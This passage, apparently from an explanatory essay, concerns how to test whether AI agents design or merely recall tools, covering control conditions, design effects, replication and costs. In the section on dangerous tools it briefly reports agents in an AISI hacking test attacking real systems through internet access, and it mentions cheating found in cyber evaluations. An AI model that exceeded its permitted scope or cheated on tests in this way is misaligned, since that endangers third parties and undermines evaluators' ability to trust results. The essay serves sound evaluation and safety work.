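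As with the server logs, the evaluator first runs the original tool on the "pour" files. In the example, the tool would report three items in A and five in C, but the correct counts are one and seven. Both pairs add up to eight, so an agent that checks only the total will not notice the mistake.

### What each explanation predicts

The last column of this table combines two claims, that the agent designed its tool and that keeping the tool helped. Except for "tool not needed", the predictions are about success on the last three files.

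| Condition | Retrieval | Hints | Extra attempts | Design and useful reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Success if a remembered program fits | Success | Success after many tries | Success |
| Relabelled | Clear drop | No drop unless the words were the hint | No drop | Little or no drop |
| Changed principle | Old rule, wrong stocks | Old rule, if the hint described it | Success only if the practice files expose the error | Tool changed to fit the new rule |
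| Tool not needed | Builds if the files look familiar | Builds if the hint suggests a tool | No clear prediction | Copies the list and seldom builds |
| Library removed | Rewrites the tool from memory | Rewrites it from the hint | No change | Lower success, or more computation |
| Another agent's library | Little change | Little change | Little change | Depends on the quality of that library |
| Equal-budget restarts | Same success | Same success | Same or higher success | Lower success |

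The first four conditions mainly test design, and the last three test reuse. An agent could pass one group and fail the other, so the evaluator has to say in advance which results would refute which claim.

The design claim fails if the agent can work through a four-line "pour" file by hand but keeps applying the old rule in the changed-principle condition. Working through the file by hand is a positive control, because an agent could also fail by misreading the description. The claim also fails if relabelling lowers the agent's success to the level of a program that only searches public code and renames variables. An agent that passes the relabelled files but fails on the changed rule probably has a template that still works when the names change.

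If the agent builds a tool about as often when the answers are already in the file as when they are not, its *d′* will be near zero and the claim that it recognises when it needs a tool fails. The reuse claim fails if restarts do as well as the full run at the same cost, or if the logs show that no stored tool ran during the last three files.

Hints are the weak point of this test, because a comment explaining how to handle the "pour" rule would produce the same results as design in the first three conditions. Before the test, the evaluator has to find such hints by reading every instruction, file name and error message the agent can see.

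### How many independent results there are

Running one model two hundred times, like testing one crow two hundred times, gives a more precise measurement of that model but reveals little about other models. Runs within one task family, such as repeats of the relabelled invoice task, are not independent either.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Their correction, the design effect, goes back to work by Leslie Kish in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). It is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

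design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of runs in each family, and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same family. With 40 families, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 200 runs therefore give about as much information as 200/3.4, or 59, independent runs. If the agent succeeds in 70% of the 200 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 percentage points either side of 70%. If the runs were all independent, it would extend about 6.

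More runs of the same families hardly help.

| Families | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 59 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 65 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 125 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The families need to be different as well as numerous. Suppose the 40 families are ten rules, each presented in four settings, such as a warehouse and a library. The 200 runs then form ten groups of 20. Even if the correlation within a group is only 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 19 independent runs.

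A correlation of 0.6 is near the low end of the range that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Using intervals that allowed for this correlation, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking. The models wrote one program per reply, at a setting that keeps answers fairly uniform. Long agent runs may vary more, so an evaluator should estimate *r* from a pilot.

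The right interval also depends on which tasks the claim covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and its *New Report* (February 2026) points out that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. When Zhou and colleagues treated all runs as independent, their intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99 problems. A claim of invention concerns tasks the agent has not seen, so it needs the wider interval for new problems.

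Evaluators also have to report what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, and four prompts produced at least one response that they judged worse than a refusal. The report doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so readers can calculate a useful rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

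To compare conditions, the evaluator finds the difference in success for each family and averages these differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference that such a test would detect 80% of the time. If the differences have a standard deviation of 30 points, a test with 40 families can detect a drop of about 14 points. That is enough to detect a collapse in success under the new rule, but not a small drop from relabelling.

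### Replication, registration and transcripts

Researchers on animal cognition have long worked with small samples, and many are uneasy about it. In a survey of 210 of them by Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 90% agreed that replication is important in their field, and 79% disagreed that researchers do enough of it. Michael Beran is more positive, and notes that the first experiment in a new series usually repeats the study that inspired it.

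Failed replications are hard to interpret because the second team has nearly always changed something. Critics can blame the new apparatus or setting, as researchers on chimpanzees' theory of mind have regularly done. AI evaluators should expect the same arguments. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) gave language models text versions of nine rodent laboratory tasks. One model's success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on interface settings, such as how many moves it made per reply. Some of that range is probably noise, since each setting had only 15 trials per task, but a replication with different software could easily reach a different result.

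A provider can also retire a model during an evaluation. In SEAR, DeepSeek-v4-flash completed only 58 of the 105 hardest robot tasks with a library because its provider retired it partway through. Evaluators who want others to be able to repeat their work should include at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

Animal researchers have responded to small samples by pooling subjects. ManyPrimates, ManyBirds and ManyDogs are networks of laboratories that support large joint studies and check the reliability of results. Agent researchers could similarly pool models, with several groups running the same task families on different models and agent software. Ten models would still count as fewer than ten independent subjects if they came from two developers and shared most of their training data.

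Unpublished results are a further problem. The researchers in Farrar's survey expected to publish a median of 80% of their studies, and 29 gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing some. Registering studies in advance shows which ones went unpublished and stops researchers from adjusting the method or analysis after seeing the data. The journal *Animal Behavior and Cognition* has committed to publishing registered studies whatever the results.

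For the warehouse test, the registration should fix the models, prompts, number of families and runs, reasons for excluding a run, and results that would refute each claim. It should also name the main comparison, because comparing six conditions with the original gives six chances of a false alarm. If each chance is 5% and they are independent, at least one false alarm will occur 26% of the time. The free software library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this across every comparison.

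Evaluators should also release the transcripts, the full records of what the agent read, wrote and ran. Outsiders needed the logs published by LEGO-Prover's developers to discover that the system hardly reused its lemmas. The *Lomekwi* logs include the four models that the researchers left out of their main size comparison, so a reader can check whether the omission mattered.

A drawback of publishing the transcripts is that they may end up in the training data of later models. Before the test, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of all the families, which proves that nobody changed them afterwards but doesn't reveal them. The evaluator can then release most of the families with the results and keep the rest for future models.

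Replication also requires researchers who are willing to do it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell complains that AI conferences often dismiss work that repeats and extends earlier results as "incremental".

### Whether the origin of a dangerous tool matters

A program that breaks into a hospital's network does the same damage whether the agent invented it or remembered it, so someone responsible for that network could reasonably ask why anyone should pay for tests to tell the two apart.

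The objection is right for harm that an agent can do today. The evaluator should drop most of these controls and let the agent use its memory, other agents' tools and as many attempts as an attacker could make, because restricting the agent would lead the evaluator to underestimate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limits on computation changes how capable agents appear and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

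Realistic test conditions can also create risks. AISI gave agents internet access in a test of hacking ability because an attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since tightened restrictions on internet access and now monitors tests as they run.

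Where an agent's tools come from matters when an evaluator wants to predict something other than the result of the same test. Suppose one agent mostly retrieves its tools and another mostly designs them, with the hypothetical success rates below.

| | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Work that is 10% unfamiliar | Work that is 50% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving agent | 70% | 10% | 64% | 40% |
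| Designing agent | 60% | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The retrieving agent looks better on mostly familiar work. Research contains more problems for which nobody has written a tool, so a forecast of automated research based on familiar work would favour the wrong agent. Success under a changed principle measures the relevant ability fairly directly, so the forecaster doesn't have to determine what happened inside either model.

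Origin also affects whether some safeguards work. Developers of AI tools for biology sometimes withhold part of a tool's method or data to limit misuse, but this gives little protection if an agent can work out the missing part. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) introduced ReproBAIT, which tests whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. An agent that can only retrieve would need the missing part to be available somewhere, but an agent that can design might not need that.

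Filtering dangerous material out of training data relies on a similar assumption. AISI found filtering effective for openly released protein models, though it may not remain effective if someone trains the model further. Filtering should work best against abilities that depend on recall.

Finally, a tool's origin affects how much the agent adds to existing dangers. An attacker could have found a public tool without the agent, though perhaps not as quickly or in a form that worked on the target.

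### What developers and institutes report in 2026

Anthropic's safety thresholds already separate known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from new ones (CB-2). Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities but judged that it did not reach CB-2, and said the second judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. R&D World describes a CB-2 model as one that can replace human expertise in creating new or heavily modified threats. These categories depend on whether the weapon is new, so they do not show whether a model designed or recalled the software it used.

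In cybersecurity tests, evaluators partly control for recall by using problems without a published answer. Irregular, a security company, tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that finds a new flaw can't have copied the finished attack, but it may still have used familiar techniques.

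Other evaluators check after a test whether the model recalled its answers. In a test run by the security company Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5 solved four security-related coding tasks that no earlier combination of model and agent had solved. Endor Labs checked for cheating and concluded that the solutions were probably genuine.

AISI uses several of the controls needed for a test of invention. It has reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, studied the effect of larger budgets, and released tools for reading transcripts. It also repeats difficult tests, and reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on one simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Those attempts alone give a 95% interval of about 11% to 60% for the model's success rate on that network, and are weak evidence about other networks.

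AISI's published summaries from January to October 2026 don't describe any test of whether agents make and keep tools unprompted. ReproBAIT comes closest, but its task is to rebuild a particular tool. The summaries also don't mention any comparison of an agent with and without its own library, or any tasks where building a tool would be pointless. These omissions make sense for an institute concerned mainly with what agents can do now.

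Government guidance focuses more on statistics and how to word claims than on controls. NIST warns that evaluators often claim more than a benchmark measures, for example by citing correct answers to mathematics questions as evidence of mathematical reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST draft on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals and avoid general claims that their results don't support. An evaluator who followed this advice would report that an agent "adapted its stock-file tools to a new rule in 70% of families", rather than that it "invents tools".

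Safeguards can also obscure which model an evaluator has tested. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect hacking, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. If the invented format looked like a security task, the evaluator might credit Fable 5 with a tool that Opus 4.8 wrote. Using stock records should avoid this, but the evaluator should still check the transcripts.

### Costs and a shorter version

Each run of a family requires 30 file attempts across the seven conditions, counting the restarts as six. With 40 families and five runs, that makes 6,000 attempts per model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts, or $1.84 each. At that price, the full test would cost about $11,000 per model. The actual cost could be very different, since in another comparison the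 cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agents were set up.

The evaluator must also pay people to write and check the families. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per family that yields the most precise score for the money. In terms of the correlation *r*, it is

best number of runs = √[((1 − *r*)/*r*) × (cost of a family / cost of a run)]

One run through all the conditions costs about $55. With a correlation of 0.6, five runs per family would be the best choice only if each family cost about $2,000 to prepare. If a family cost $200, one or two runs would be better. At that cost, running 40 families five times would take about $19,000 and be equivalent to 59 independent runs. For the same money, the evaluator could run 61 families twice, which is equivalent to 76. Estimating the correlation requires at least two runs per family.

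An evaluator with little time could use 12 families, two runs and four conditions: original, changed principle, tool not needed, and equal-budget restarts. This takes 432 attempts and costs about $800. The invented format already makes recall of a finished tool unlikely, so relabelling is the easiest origin control to drop. Without the other two library conditions, the evaluator can test whether keeping a library works better than restarting, but not whether a poor result comes from writing bad tools or misusing good ones.

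The smaller test can detect only large effects. If the differences between families again had a standard deviation of 30 points, the smallest drop it could reliably detect would be about 27 points. With only two runs per family, the differences would probably vary more, so this minimum would be higher. A small drop or no drop would therefore be weak evidence that the agent had adapted.

Software can reduce the cost further. The tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. AISI's *Early Stopping* describes a similar option in Inspect, the institute's free testing software, to skip further repeats of a task once the results agree. The evaluator should register the stopping rule in advance, because someone who stops whenever the agent is ahead will overstate its success.
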